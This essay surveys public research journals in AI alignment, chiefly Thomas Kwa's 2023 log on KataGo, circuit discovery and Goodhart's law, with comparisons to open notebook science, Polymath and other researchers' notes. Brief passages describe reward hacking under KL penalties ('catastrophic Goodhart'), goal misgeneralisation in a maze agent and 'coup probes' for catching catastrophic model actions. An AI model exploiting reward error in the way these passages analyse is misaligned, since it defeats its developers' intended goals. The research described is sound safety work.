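# Public research logs and project diaries on AI alignment forums

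## What a public research log is and how to judge one

A research log is a dated, public record that a researcher writes in instalments while the work is going on. In AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, a small number of researchers have kept such logs on two linked websites, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, and on personal blogs. Others have published forecasts of their own results, histories of projects that worked, or post-mortems of projects that didn't. These documents can contain information that journal articles leave out. How far a reader can trust them to show what the researcher believed at the time depends largely on when the researcher wrote them.

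In November 2023 Thomas Kwa wanted to learn how KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go, plans ahead, so he was trying to retarget it to choose the worst move available. Early training runs looked promising because a very sparse set of changes to the network was enough to make it play terribly. In his entry for Monday 13 November in *Thomas Kwa’s research journal*, he reported that he had finally plotted the moves and found that the network was simply playing in the top left or bottom left corner. Getting that far had taken him about 14 days of work, and he wished he had looked sooner. He planned to rerun the training with moves near the edge forbidden, hoping the next worst move would be less trivial, but he set the project aside for the time being without knowing whether the fix would work.

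For comparison, another write-up describes a project on a network that plays Othello, a simpler board game. Its author wrote it after getting the main results, which took about 20 hours, and calls the narrative somewhat stylised. It includes moments when the author was stuck, but the reader already knows that the project succeeded. The central idea was that the network keeps track of "my pieces" and "your pieces", where a human would think of black and white. The author admits to not remembering exactly how they came up with it.

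Unlike the Othello author, Kwa could not say on 13 November which steps had mattered or which habits were worth copying. Kwa's entry, written in the hours after a promising result failed, records what had been spent on it and what Kwa decided to do next, before knowing whether that decision was a good one.

### The two forums

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, started LessWrong in 2009 as a community blog about human reasoning. His writing on AI risk drew in many people who shared his concern, and AI has been a main topic there ever since. Readers vote posts and comments up or down, and the resulting score is called karma. The LessWrong team asks people to upvote what they want to see more of. Users with more karma of their own cast heavier votes, so a score of 40 may come from far fewer than 40 people. Karma therefore measures what established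 readers want to see, and is weak evidence that a finding is correct. A log entry about two weeks of work that led to no results could score badly and still be the most useful thing its author wrote that month.

The same team launched the Alignment Forum in 2018 for researchers in the field. According to the forum's 2021 Q&A page, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, about 50 to 100 members could post there without review. Everybody else could submit work for approval, or post on LessWrong and hope that a member would promote it. Forum posts also appear on LessWrong automatically, with a separate karma count. The team was selective about members but fairly relaxed about subject matter. It welcomed anything a researcher would bring up with a colleague in the lab, which leaves room for unfinished work.

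Rougher material can go in shortform, a LessWrong page where one author posts brief notes as comments. LessWrong's *Shortform Beta Launch* described shortform as writing that is short or done quickly, including brainstorming. The site now labels these notes "quick takes". Only the page's owner can start a new thread on it. Each note has its own date and karma, so a shortform page is well suited to a diary.

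Kwa used a different feature, the dialogue. *Announcing Dialogues*, the LessWrong team's post opening the feature to all users, describes it as a space for a few invited people to talk in public, in an editor modelled on Google Docs. Kwa used it to write a monologue because he could keep adding entries to one post. The only interruption is a question from a collaborator, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, about what became of another project. The text of a dialogue can be edited after publication, which affects how far readers can trust the dates of its entries.

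### What the logs are mostly about

Most of the surviving logs come from mechanistic interpretability, research that tries to work out how a neural network's internal parts compute its outputs. A network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers can read every activation, but it is hard to know what they mean.

One approach is to look for circuits, small sets of a network's parts and connections that are each claimed to carry out one task. A standard test is to switch off or scramble everything outside the circuit and see whether the network can still do the task. Kwa's second project was a method for finding circuits automatically.

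Another tool is the linear probe, a simple linear model that learns to read a given fact off the activations. If **a** is the list of activations, the probe computes

w · **a** + b

and training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until the result is high when the fact holds and low when it doesn't. In Othello the fact might be that a particular square has a black piece on it. A successful probe shows that the information is present in an easily readable form. It does not show that the network uses the information. To find that out, a researcher has to change the activations and watch what happens to the output.

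Single neurons are often hard to interpret because one neuron responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that the network packs in more concepts than it has neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to unpack them. It rewrites the activations as a weighted sum of directions from a large dictionary,

**a** ≈ f₁**d**₁ + f₂**d**₂ + … + fₙ**d**ₙ

and a penalty during training pushes nearly all of the weights f to zero for any one input. Researchers call the directions features, and hope that each stands for one thing a person could name.

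This sort of work suits a diary. An experiment can take an afternoon, so there is usually something to report. Researchers also have to retract claims fairly often, because a striking graph can have a mundane cause, as Kwa's did.

### Four kinds of document

The easiest way to sort these documents is by what the author knew on the day of writing.

A *running journal* is a research log in the sense above. It consists largely of contemporaneous entries, which are passages written before the author knew the outcome of what they describe. A *recorded prediction* is a forecast that a researcher writes down before seeing the result, preferably with a probability. It can be a single line and covers much less than a journal, but it records one belief precisely.

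A *retrospective account* describes how a project went and is written by someone who already knows the outcome. Its main weakness is hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know an outcome to judge it more foreseeable than it was or to misremember their own earlier forecast. A *failure report* is also retrospective and has the same weakness, but it covers a project that its author abandoned or that ended in a negative result, meaning that a method did not work or an expected effect did not appear. Failure reports get their own category because they are the most direct remedy for selective reporting, where researchers publish some projects or results and not others depending on how they came out.

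Actual documents mix these. In his 13 November entry, for example, Kwa predicted that the algorithm for his circuit project would take two days to write, and on the 15th he reported that the basic code was done. A retrospective account may include notes written at the time, and those notes count as contemporaneous even though the text around them does not.

Researchers commonly keep journals. In *Rylan's Approach to Research*, the machine-learning researcher Rylan Schaeffer asks his collaborators to maintain two documents: a daily personal journal, organised however they like, and a deck of slides with the key plots for everyone else. Most labs probably divide their records in a similar way. Publishing the journal is unusual. Kwa did so because he thought that junior safety researchers get poor feedback and that scientists were very likely repeating one another's mistakes. He thought publishing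 his own might help a little, and readers might tell him what he was doing wrong.

### Open notebooks and Polymath

Scientists in other fields tried this earlier. Jean-Claude Bradley, an organic chemist at Drexel University, coined the term "open notebook science" in September 2006. In an interview the following month, *Jean-Claude Bradley on open source science* (2006), he said that almost everything a chemist does in the lab goes unpublished because the experiment failed, needs repeating, or worked but doesn't fit into a bigger story. So his group put its lab book straight onto a wiki and kept writing normal papers.

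Bradley set a strict standard. He told Poynder (2010), in *Interview With Jean-Claude Bradley*, that there should be "no insider information", meaning the group should know nothing that an outsider couldn't deduce from the notebook. Researchers had to post their raw data online within hours, including data from failed experiments. If they shared only some experiments or shared them late, he called it partial or pseudo open notebook science. Kwa's journal would fall in that weaker class, since it consists of roughly daily thoughts without the underlying data. Few chemists or biologists had followed Bradley by 2010, partly because posting a result in an open notebook rules out patenting it in most of the world.

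The Polymath project of 2009 was closer to a live diary, though with many authors. The Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers wondered whether a crowd could solve a problem that does not break up naturally into subtasks. Nielsen took up the same question on his own blog in *Is massively collaborative mathematics possible?* Gowers proposed a special case of the density Hales–Jewett theorem, which popular accounts describe as a statement about noughts and crosses in many dimensions. Mathematicians had already proved it by advanced methods, but he wanted a more elementary proof. Science News' *Mathematics by collaboration* reports that he wanted only to find out whether his proposed strategy was workable, so a well-explained failure would have counted as a result.

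He also asked contributors not to do calculations on paper on their own, because everyone was meant to show their thinking. In the *Nature* article excerpted in Open Access News' *More on the Polymath project* (2009), Gowers and Michael Nielsen counted 27 people and about 800 substantive comments, totaling some 170,000 words, over 37 days. On 10 March Gowers announced that he was confident the contributors had proved the special case, and that the argument extended to the full theorem. He and Nielsen described the working record as the first complete public account of how a serious mathematical result came about.

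Barany (2010), in *‘[B]ut this is blog maths and we’re free to make up conventions’*, went through the same blogs more than half a year later and was more guarded. Participants had treated the no-paper rule as a guideline, and they had edited some posts and removed others. He also thought a reader who already knows the proof succeeded can never fully recover what a comment meant at the time. Barany describes Polymath1 as the most successful of a series of such experiments. Less successful ones would also have left records, but fewer people would have read them.

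### Five checks

These precedents suggest what to ask of an alignment log, a prediction, or an account of a project good or bad.

1. Did the author write the passage before knowing the outcome? The passage is the right unit, because a single entry can look both ways. Kwa wrote that he had been a bit suspicious of the KataGo runs before he plotted the moves, but he wrote that after plotting them. The suspicion was probably real (something made him look), yet it is a recollection, if a fresh one. His hope for the next training run is contemporaneous in the full sense.

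2. Can a reader confirm the date from outside? A heading that the author types proves little. Kwa's headings give a weekday and a date but no year; 13 November fell on a Monday in 2023, the year in which LessWrong opened dialogues to everyone, so the fit is good, but he could have revised the text later. Automatic timestamps are better, with limits. Barany points out that they record first publication and miss later edits, and that WordPress once put 17 November on a post that Gowers said he was writing on the 20th. He adds that users notice such errors and complain, which makes the uncorrected dates more believable. Bradley's solution, in a talk whose abstract appears in Suber (2008), in *More on open notebook science*, was to keep the notebook on a third party's wiki that tracks and time-stamps each contribution. Replies from other people, archived copies and code on another site can serve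 the same purpose.

3. Is the expectation precise enough to be wrong? Two days for an algorithm is. Kwa's companion guess, that running the benchmarks might take lots more effort, excludes almost nothing, and "less trivial" needs a definition before anyone can score it. Probabilities help, although a single forecast of 70% is compatible with either outcome. A reader needs a batch of them to see whether about seven in ten came true.

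4. Are dead ends included? Bradley's group did not delete bad solubility measurements. They marked them "DONOTUSE", which kept them out of ordinary searches and left them in the database for anybody who wanted to investigate. The same question applies to whole projects. A researcher could describe every wrong turn in the one project that worked and never mention four others that went nowhere.

5. Does the author say what is missing? Nobody publishes everything, and a gap does less harm when readers know it is there. Kwa listed six projects at the outset and warned that he would write mostly about three, so a long silence on one of the others doesn't mean that it failed. Bradley found that a fuller record makes silence informative. He followed the open notebook of Mat Todd, a chemist in Sydney, and noticed that a reaction his own lab used could make the compounds Todd needed. Because Todd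 had posted all the details of his experiments, Bradley could be sure that Todd had not tried it, and so he ran the reaction himself. Had Todd posted only selected experiments, the absence of that reaction from his notebook would have told Bradley very little.

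## Journals kept while the work was going on

Kwa called his journal a record of his "~daily" research thoughts. It opens with a note on the state of his projects as of 12 November 2023, followed by seven entries dated from 13 November to 5 December, about one every three days. A copy from October 2025 has no later entries. The last entry mentions tasks for the next day and gives no reason for stopping, so he probably meant to continue.

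His six projects, which he described as disconnected, were:

- finding out how KataGo plans, with Adrià Garriga-Alonso of the safety research organisation FAR AI
- a better method for finding circuits, with Garriga-Alonso and David Udell
- a tutorial on using TransformerLens, a software library for inspecting language models, with other kinds of network
- proofs of the accuracy of small networks in Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, with Jason Gross and Rajashree Agrawal
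- demonstrations and theory about Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good guide once somebody optimises for it
- helping Peter Barnett and Jeremy Gillen finish some work from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Kwa had left

Kwa expected to write mostly about the first three, but over the next three weeks KataGo got one entry and the tutorial none. The circuit project came up in all seven entries, Goodhart in four and the proofs in three.

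### Fourteen days to reach a corner

KataGo's network has a policy output, which suggests moves, and a value output, which estimates who is winning. Kwa and Garriga-Alonso were training a mask, a set of switches on the network's internal parts, to make the policy choose moves that the value output rated as low as possible. In the promising early runs, the mask was sparse, meaning very few switches had to change.

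Kwa said he might explain the idea more fully later but never did, so a reader has to guess why a sparse mask was good news. He probably reasoned that if KataGo contains machinery that searches ahead for good moves, changing a few parts might reverse the aim of the search while leaving the machinery intact. The location of those parts would then show where the network stores its aim. A network that had to learn bad play from scratch would presumably need many more changes.

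But a network can also play terribly by ignoring the board. A stone in the very corner surrounds almost no territory, so for much of the game it's close to a wasted turn, and a network needs very little machinery to play there. Kwa was tracking how bad the moves were and how sparse the mask was, and both numbers would look excellent whether or not the network was responding to the position. He had to look at the moves themselves to see whether they changed with the position, so he adapted some plotting code from an earlier FAR AI paper on attacking Go programs.

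Kwa's figure of 14 days was for all the work it took to get as far as the plots. That would include building the training setup, which he could reuse, so plotting earlier would have saved some unknown part of the 14 days. His planned fix was to allow only moves on the third line from the edge or further in, which rules out just one kind of trivial behaviour. A network could still learn to play the same third-line point every time, and the mask might be just as sparse. KataGo does not appear in the journal again.

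### The two-day estimate

The next project was edge-level subnetwork probing. Think of a network as a set of components joined by connections, or edges, along which the output of one component feeds into later ones. Subnetwork probing gives each part a switch m between 0 and 1 and trains the switches to minimise

(error on the task) + λ × (sum of all the switches)

The second term pushes switches towards 0, so the parts that stay on should be the ones the task needs. The constant λ sets how hard it pushes. The node-level version has one switch per component, and turning it off removes the component entirely. The edge-level version has one switch per connection, so a component can keep influencing one part of the network but not another. This gives finer control but requires training many more switches, since N components can have up to N(N − 1)/2 connections between them.

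Kwa wanted to compare his edge-level version of subnetwork probing with ACDC, an algorithm that goes through a network's edges and removes those that make little difference to the output. The ACDC paper had compared ACDC with subnetwork probing only at node level, which he thought had severely handicapped subnetwork probing. Since the node-level version was already competitive, he asked on 15 November whether the edge-level version could beat ACDC. He thought it might even beat attribution patching, a faster method that uses gradients to estimate each edge's importance.

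His two-day estimate for the algorithm was about right, and the journal contains several other small plans and forecasts that a reader can check.

| Entry | Plan or forecast | What he reported later |
|---|---|---|
| 13 Nov | Two days to write the algorithm | Basic code finished by 15 Nov |
| 13 Nov | "Maybe lots more effort" for benchmarks | Still on the simplest benchmark on 5 Dec |
| 15 Nov | Two days on job-like applications and the proofs project | Applications submitted by 20 Nov |
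| 20 Nov | Work out how to run the ACDC benchmarks the next day | On 25 Nov, could not make sense of the benchmark code in a reasonable time |
| 20 Nov | Probably only two updates that week, because of Thanksgiving | Entries on 20 and 25 Nov |
| 27 Nov | Should figure out the remaining benchmarks the next day | On 5 Dec, had spent much of the week confused by the simplest one |

The applications were to MATS, a programme that places junior researchers with alignment mentors.

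The sample is tiny, but the errors are all in the same direction. Kwa was accurate about code he was writing himself and too optimistic about getting someone else's benchmarks to work. The vague half of the 13 November forecast took the most time. A final write-up would rarely include these details, which could help a new researcher plan a similar comparison.

The entries also show that one reason for doing the project became somewhat less convincing while the work continued. On 15 November Kwa began wondering whether circuits could help with unlearning, since finding and disabling the circuit for a task might remove the model's ability to do it. On the 25th he sketched a "tech tree", a diagram of which advances in alignment would make others possible. He listed removing capabilities as one of the main uses for better circuit discovery, and concluded that working on circuit discovery was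 likely to be useful.

Three days later Kwa found a paper by Bayazit and colleagues that removed knowledge from a model with an improved form of subnetwork probing. He wrote that this was over half of what he wanted circuit discovery to do eventually. The same day he talked to Buck Shlegeris, one of the mentors he had applied to. Kwa came away thinking that someone who wants to remove capabilities should perhaps optimise for that directly, without going through interpretability. They also discussed "coup probes", which are meant to catch a model attempting something catastrophic, as a possibly easier alternative, but Kwa was not convinced. He thought he would have to choose between circuit discovery for its own sake and methods aimed at removal.

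On 5 December he was still working on the circuit code. If he had written a paper's introduction then, he could honestly have begun with whichever motive he still had. The journal records in his own words what he believed on 25 November, including the uses he expected to matter.

### A circuit with two edges

To test a circuit-finding method, researchers need a network whose circuit they already know. The Tracr compiler provides one by turning a short program in the RASP language into a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, whose weights carry out that program. The tracr-reverse network reverses a list, and its canonical circuit has 11 edges.

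Kwa's method found a two-edge circuit that performed nearly perfectly. One edge ran from the token embeddings, which encode the items in the list, to an attention head, which copies information between positions. The other ran from the head to the output. Kwa suspected a bug and wrote more and more tests, but the code was fine.

The explanation lies in how the method switches an edge off. In resampling ablation, the researcher doesn't delete the activation on an edge. He replaces it with the activation that the same edge carries on another, randomly chosen input. Write a(x) for the activation on input x and a(x′) for the replacement. If

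a(x) = a(x′) for every pair of valid inputs,

then the swap changes nothing, and the edge looks unnecessary however heavily the network relies on it. Kwa found that one of the network's middle layers had the same output on every valid input. So did the positional embeddings, which encode where each item sits.

This makes sense for reversing. In a list of fixed length n, the item in position i of the output always comes from position n + 1 − i of the input. The network still has to compute where to copy from, but the answer is the same for every list. Only the items vary, and they travel along the two edges that the method kept. (This is an interpretation of Kwa's finding, since he had not yet worked out how the parts of the program corresponded to the parts of the network.) Replacing activations with zeros would presumably have made the other edges matter again, because the network would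 have lost the information about where to copy from.

So the two circuits differ, but neither is wrong. The 11-edge circuit contains the connections that the program uses, and the 2-edge circuit contains the connections whose content depends on the input.

On 25 November, Kwa listed three problems with existing circuit-finding methods: they failed validity checks on tracr networks, they worked on neurons and attention heads when autoencoder features might be the right unit, and they handled redundant circuitry poorly. He considered the tracr failures severe and planned to keep trying methods on those benchmarks until he had solved the problem. By 5 December he knew that on the simplest benchmark, under the kind of ablation he used, a method could miss nine of the 11 edges and still be right. This undercut his plan, because some of the failures might have come from the scoring rather than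 the methods.

He didn't draw that conclusion in the journal. A reader can draw it only because the journal still includes the plan alongside the result. A tidied account would probably have left out the plan and presented the 2-edge circuit as a caution about resampling.

The longest gap in the journal is the week before 5 December, when Kwa was confused. He described the suspected bug only after learning that there was no bug, just as he described his suspicion about KataGo after plotting the moves. The best-told episodes in the journal are therefore short retrospective accounts, written a few days later at most. The strictly contemporaneous entries are the plans, estimates and hopes (the two days, the third line, the question about ACDC). To record the confusing week as it happened, Kwa would have had to write something like "two edges, nearly perfect loss, probably a bug" on, say, 1 December.

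### Where the six projects went

At least two of the projects became papers with Kwa among the authors, within eight months of the last entry.

The proofs project led to a paper in June 2024, *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, then proved lower bounds on each network's accuracy. The simplest proof runs the network on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs, which takes around 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations.

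A shorter proof needs some understanding of the network. The team found that it attends exponentially more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to, and that the order of the numbers hardly matters. This let them check only sequences with at most three distinct numbers and assume the worst case for order. The change cut the computation by a factor of roughly four million, to about 2²⁵ operations, but lowered the guaranteed accuracy from 99.9% to 95.3%. Even shorter proofs, at about 2²¹ operations, guaranteed 70% or less, and the weakest guaranteed almost nothing.

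The proofs ran into a problem that Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless errors. Some parts of the network look like noise. A proof has to allow for the worst way the noise in one part could combine with the noise in the next, even when the actual effect is small, and those worst cases add up. This is a serious limit on the whole approach, and the team reported it in the paper's abstract. Kwa did not mention it in his journal, where all he wrote about the proofs was that he needed to get back up to date with the project, and that on 28 November he, Gross and Agrawal had met the alignment researcher Paul Christiano to discuss their results and how to make them publishable. The method has had some use since. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats it as a way to grade any causal account of a network's workings, and cites two further papers on it.

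The Goodhart project is better documented. On 15 November Kwa reported that he and Aryan Bhatt had thought of a counterexample the night before to an idea for extending the earlier results. He was disappointed because it meant that light-tailed error alone would not be enough to beat Goodhart's law. On the 25th, answering Garriga-Alonso's question about the experiments, Kwa said he first wanted to prove a result for the case where the error is not independent of the true value, so that he could choose the most convincing demonstration. By the 28th he had a proof sketch, which he thought was not very significant but should go in the paper "if I ever write one".

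In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a language model to score well on a reward learned from people's judgements. The learned reward always contains some error. To try to stop the model from exploiting this error, developers usually add a penalty based on KL divergence, which measures how far the model's behaviour has moved from that of the original model.

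A simplified calculation shows why the tails of the error matter. Let q be the probability that the original model produces an output whose reward exceeds some high value t purely through error. A new policy that produces such outputs with a small probability p gains about p × t in reward and incurs a penalty of about p × log(p/q).

If the tail is light, say q = e⁻ᵗ, the penalty is also about p × t, so it grows as fast as the gain. If the tail is heavy, say q = 1/t², the penalty grows only with log t. Setting p = 1/√t then gives a gain of √t, so as t increases, the gain grows without limit while the penalty shrinks towards zero. Since p shrinks too, the model almost always behaves as it did before and is no more useful. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

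In their abstract, Kwa and colleagues present the light-tailed case as a positive result, in which the optimal policies reach arbitrarily high utility with a looser penalty. They leave out the disappointment of 14 November, which is reasonable because abstracts have no room for rejected ideas. But someone who reads only the abstract could be more confident in light tails than Kwa was at the time.

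Kwa's project list called for demonstrations of the catastrophe. The abstract instead reports that the team measured the tails of existing reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed error, which is the safer case. It adds that heavy tails are common elsewhere and could appear in future rewards. This is a reasonable way to present the finding, but readers who have seen the project list can weigh the closing warning knowing that the team had planned to demonstrate the failure.

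*InterpBench* (2024), a useful sequel to the circuit project, is a set of 86 small transformers with known circuits, built to test methods like Kwa's. ACDC was substantially better at finding the true circuits than either the node or the edge version of subnetwork probing, and statistically indistinguishable from a variant of attribution patching. The answer to the question of 15 November is therefore no, at least on these networks. Someone who sees only the final ranking might think this was obvious all along, but the journal shows that at least one informed researcher had thought a yes quite possible.

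One of the journal's doubts remains in the paper. On 25 November Kwa worried that a method could do better on tracr networks but worse on networks that had learned their task through training. The *InterpBench* networks partly address this because they are trained to implement tracr circuits, and so resemble ordinary networks more closely. The paper lists as limitations that the networks are very small and have one circuit each, and argues that a method that fails on them will not be faithful on a leading language model. But a method's success on them would still leave Kwa's question open.

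KataGo, the tutorial and the MIRI work drop out of the journal before anything comes of them, which is no sign that they failed.

Most of what the papers lose from the journal entries is optimism and the order of events. The papers keep the technical limits, sometimes more fully than the journal does, but they leave out wrong estimates and which result the researchers had wanted. *Notes* (Tan, 2026), a page of selections from the alignment researcher Daniel Tan's shortform, describes drafting a paper in chronological order and then reorganizing it around its claims. This would remove the order of events even when nobody has anything to hide.

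### The entries changed after publication

Kwa seems to have edited his entries. A copy of the journal on GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading LessWrong, stops after two entries and looks like an earlier version. In it, Kwa begins the first entry "Yesterday (Monday 11⁄13)" and says he will start on subnetwork probing today. In the longer version, he puts the entry under a Monday heading and says he will start tomorrow. He probably wrote the entry on Tuesday 14 November and later reworded it to fit the Monday heading.

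Kwa's stated reason for writing also changed. In the early, short version, he says he is trying out the dialogue feature as a research log and hopes to show people some of his process and get feedback. Only the long version argues that junior researchers get poor feedback and that scientists keep repeating mistakes. This reads like a founding purpose, but he seems to have added it once the journal was under way, though he may well have had it in mind from the beginning. The description of the MIRI work got shorter. The early version mentions editing an argument that misaligned mesa-optimizers (trained systems that pursue goals of their own) are very likely.

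The 14 days, the corner, the two-day estimate and the hope of beating ACDC appear in both versions in nearly identical words, which is decent evidence that Kwa did not later edit his forecasts to look better. But the short copy already contains the entry of 15 November, in which he reports finishing the code, so it can't prove that he wrote down the two-day estimate before he finished. For that, readers have to rely on the phrasing, on any comments people left in between, and on his lack of an obvious reason to cheat.

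He also marked changes inconsistently. The entry for 20 November reads "two four days off for Thanksgiving", apparently a correction with the old number left in, but the change from "today" to "tomorrow" is not marked.

### An archived copy

Nicky Case, who makes illustrated explainers about AI safety, published notes on six independent research projects at once in October 2024 and linked to a copy that the Internet Archive had saved on 2 October (Case, 2024). Case labelled later additions with dates, such as "Update Oct 5". Anybody can compare the live page with the archived copy to see whether anything else changed. The archived copy shows that the text existed by 2 October, but not when Case had the ideas.

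The most useful case is the fourth project, a proposed remedy for Goodhart's law. Case suggests rewarding an agent on many metrics whose weaknesses differ, and capping what each can contribute:

reward = min(1, metric₁) + min(1, metric₂) + … + min(1, metricₘ)

With the cap, a "cheat" that drives one metric very high earns at most one point, so the agent has to put effort into the true goal to score well across all the metrics. Case had tried a sloppy simulation the year before and now planned a more rigorous one. It would generate random networks linking one true goal and several cheats to the metrics, let an agent divide a fixed budget of effort among the goal and the cheats, and compare a single metric with an uncapped and a capped sum. According to an update of 9 October, Case had run the simulation and the capped sum worked.

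If the copy of 2 October includes the plan, the plan counts as a contemporaneous entry with a date that readers can verify independently. No single passage in Kwa's journal has such a date. The plan is still fairly loose, and it didn't specify the probability that a given cheat could affect a given metric. Case later set that probability to 1, so every cheat could affect every metric. The update shows one randomly generated example. The claim of "a robust way to beat Goodhart's" in the project's summary is undated, but readers could check the archived copy to see whether that confidence came before or after the new simulation.

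The other projects show more of the process. For the first, Case built a chatbot that asks people open questions and estimates what they value using Bayes' rule:

P(value | answer) ∝ P(answer | value) × P(value)

Case's prototype keeps asking about whatever it is most uncertain of. In a postscript, Case writes "Ugh" and reports spending over a week on the prototype and outline before finding that Austin, Korikov, Toroghi and Sanner had posted essentially the same idea less than two months earlier. Case left the enthusiastic original pitch above the postscript. Case lists some differences between the projects but admits they are probably small tweaks.

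The second project repeated a study by another researcher, Egg Syntax, in which GPT-3.5 guessed the gender of writers with about 80% accuracy. Case got about 64%, apparently mainly because OpenAI had withdrawn the interface Syntax used. Case asked the model to compare essays and propose explanations, but judged its answers to be rubbish. In tests of later hypotheses about writing style, the model's accuracy fell sharply for male writers but did not change for female writers. Case, not the model, came up with the explanation that finally changed the results for female writers, which was that people write about friends and relatives of their own gender. Case still could not make sense of the pattern and left the remark "I don't get it" in the published log.

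This is a recollection from soon after the event, like Kwa's account of the two edges. The asymmetry, however, was still unexplained when Case wrote, and including it guards slightly against selective reporting. Listing six projects at the start is a stronger guard, because readers learn how many there were before anyone knows which will succeed. Three had reached what Case called a minimum viable prototype, and three were at an earlier stage.

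### Series that mostly record ideas

Shoshannah Tekofsky describes *Research Journals*, a LessWrong series, as weekly notes, musings and ideas from a six-month effort to learn about AI safety. The series has seven posts, whereas six months of weekly notes would come to about 26. The index page gives each post's age only in rounded years, so it doesn't show whether Tekofsky wrote weekly for a while and stopped or spread the posts over the whole period.

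Judging by their titles, most are essays on a topic: "Three Alignment Schemas & Their Problems", "Loose Threads on Intelligence", and "A Simple Alignment Typology". Two, "Research Principles for 6 Months of AI Alignment Studies" and "Short Notes on Research Process", are about method. A series like this can show how a writer's views of a field developed. It's less useful than Kwa's journal for finding out details such as how long a step took or what the author expected from an experiment.

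Tan's shortform has lasted much longer. On 15 January 2025, Tan wrote that he had posted notes on LessWrong every day for about two weeks instead of keeping them private. Some only recorded a question or an observation. He found the experience hugely positive because the notes made it easier to get feedback and to see how his thinking changed, and longer pieces were easier to write because they could build on earlier ones. He planned to mostly keep going and perhaps distil the notes into full posts every week or month.

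It is hard to tell from the selection how long the daily habit lasted. It has seven notes from January 2025, one from February, three from March, three from the rest of the year, and five from between February and June 2026. Tan chose which notes to display, so the smaller number of later notes could reflect his taste as much as his output. Each note links to the original on LessWrong. *All of Daniel Tan's Comments + Replies*, the unselected feed, is closer to a log and includes conversations with readers and rough notes from a workshop on choosing projects. In one reply, Tan tells someone who had missed some relevant papers that posting about one's interests where like-minded people will see it is probably among the better ways to find such work, and he offers a call.

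That would have helped Case, and perhaps Kwa, who heard about the Bayazit paper through an acquaintance on a chat server. It is one of the better practical arguments for publishing notes early. Tan later became less worried about duplication, and wrote in June 2026 that he used to abandon projects he was excited about because others had said they would do them. He now thought this was too neurotic, since the others might never do the work, or might do a different version, and he would often have learned a lot from doing it anyway.

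Most of the selected notes are ideas or advice, on subjects from hidden reasoning in language models to strategy in party games. In March 2025 Tan advised researchers to treat their experiment code as a logbook, with one folder per experiment and the date in its name, so that each result on a slide can be traced to the code that produced it. He also said that logging his work helped him notice when he was stuck. Tan publishes his thinking and keeps the record of his experiments in the dated folders, which is close to the division that Schaeffer asks of his collaborators.

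Those folders would do well on the second check, because a large body of code is hard to backdate convincingly on a site that records each change. They would do badly on the third, because a folder called 2025-03-25 with an experiment in it shows what somebody ran but not what they expected.

### Why journals stop

None of these writers gives a reason for stopping. Case's notes were a single page with two dated updates, and Tekofsky's series had a planned end. Tan was still posting in June 2026. Kwa's journal is the only one that plainly broke off. In his last entry, he wrote that he had got into two of the MATS groups he had applied to, had a meeting the next day, had to decide by Friday, and was then flying to NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Someone with that schedule could easily skip a week of entries, and a daily journal is awkward to resume after such a gap.

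Embarrassment probably doesn't explain the silence, even though he had just written up a week of confusion. He had started the journal with the KataGo corner, and he had never seemed to mind reporting that sort of thing. The silence also doesn't mean that the work was going badly, since two papers came out of it by the following July.

Other researchers may stop their journals when they join a company. Tan suspects that AI laboratories have alignment research they can never publish because it is too close to commercial secrets about training. If so, a researcher who takes a job there would have to give up an open journal even if they valued it. No author of the logs covered here reports stopping for this reason.

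The form probably matters too. A shortform note can be two sentences about anything, and a month without one is unremarkable. Kwa had promised near-daily entries on projects that each needed an explanation, and he was writing up his confusions only once he could explain them. Waiting until then makes the entries better to read, but it also guarantees gaps in the weeks when the research is hardest to understand.

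Case ended the page with "Let's see in one year's time if any of these go anywhere." Kwa's readers had no such date. A date at least lets readers distinguish a project that is still running from one whose update is overdue.

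## Predictions written down before the results

Most of Kwa's forecasts were about his schedule. Earlier that year, another MATS team had tried to record what it expected its experiments to show. Alex Turner and his mentees, Ulisse Mini and Peli Grietzer, were studying a network that steers a mouse through a maze towards a piece of cheese.

By around the start of March 2023, the team had finished a first phase of experiments but published none of it. Turner, who posts as TurnTrout, then posted a questionnaire, *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*, asking readers for probabilities on what the team would report. He said each team member had recorded predictions throughout the project, partly to guard against hindsight bias. He also committed to sharing the results whether or not they were impressive or confirmed his first hunches. The team published the main results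 on 11 March.

### The mouse and the cheese

Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained the network by reinforcement learning. It takes a picture of the whole maze and outputs a probability for each move the mouse can make. The mouse starts in the bottom-left corner and earns a reward of 10 for reaching the cheese. In training, the cheese always appeared in the 5×5 block of squares at the top right, so heading for the top right was nearly always a good start. Turner's team wanted to know what the network does when the cheese can be anywhere.

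This is a small case of goal misgeneralisation, where a system stays competent in a new setting but pursues a goal that only coincided with the intended one in training. Turner favoured shard theory, the view that trained agents have several goals, or "shards", each of which becomes active in situations like those where it used to earn reward.

In some mazes the cheese lies on the way to the corner, so the mouse's path doesn't show which of the two goals it is pursuing. The informative mazes have a decision square, a tile on the path from bottom left to top right where the mouse must either continue to the corner or turn off for the cheese.

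Turner asked readers, among other things:

- whether the team could edit the network's activations so that the mouse got the cheese 50%, 70%, 90% or 99% less often, without cutting its arrivals at the corner by more than a quarter
- whether a linear probe about halfway through the network could recover the cheese's coordinates with over 70% accuracy
- whether hand-editing at most 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% or 10% of the activations could send the mouse to a range of chosen places in at least 75% of random mazes
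- how they would divide 100% between three descriptions of the network: it plans towards a single objective, it has several goals that depend on context, or it has "something else weirder" than either

### What the team found

In *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, Turner, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) first looked at the network's behaviour. In mazes with a decision square, the mouse got the cheese 69.1% of the time. They fitted a regression on four distances to 8,000 mazes and tested it on 2,000 more, where it predicted whether the mouse would get the cheese with 83.3% accuracy.

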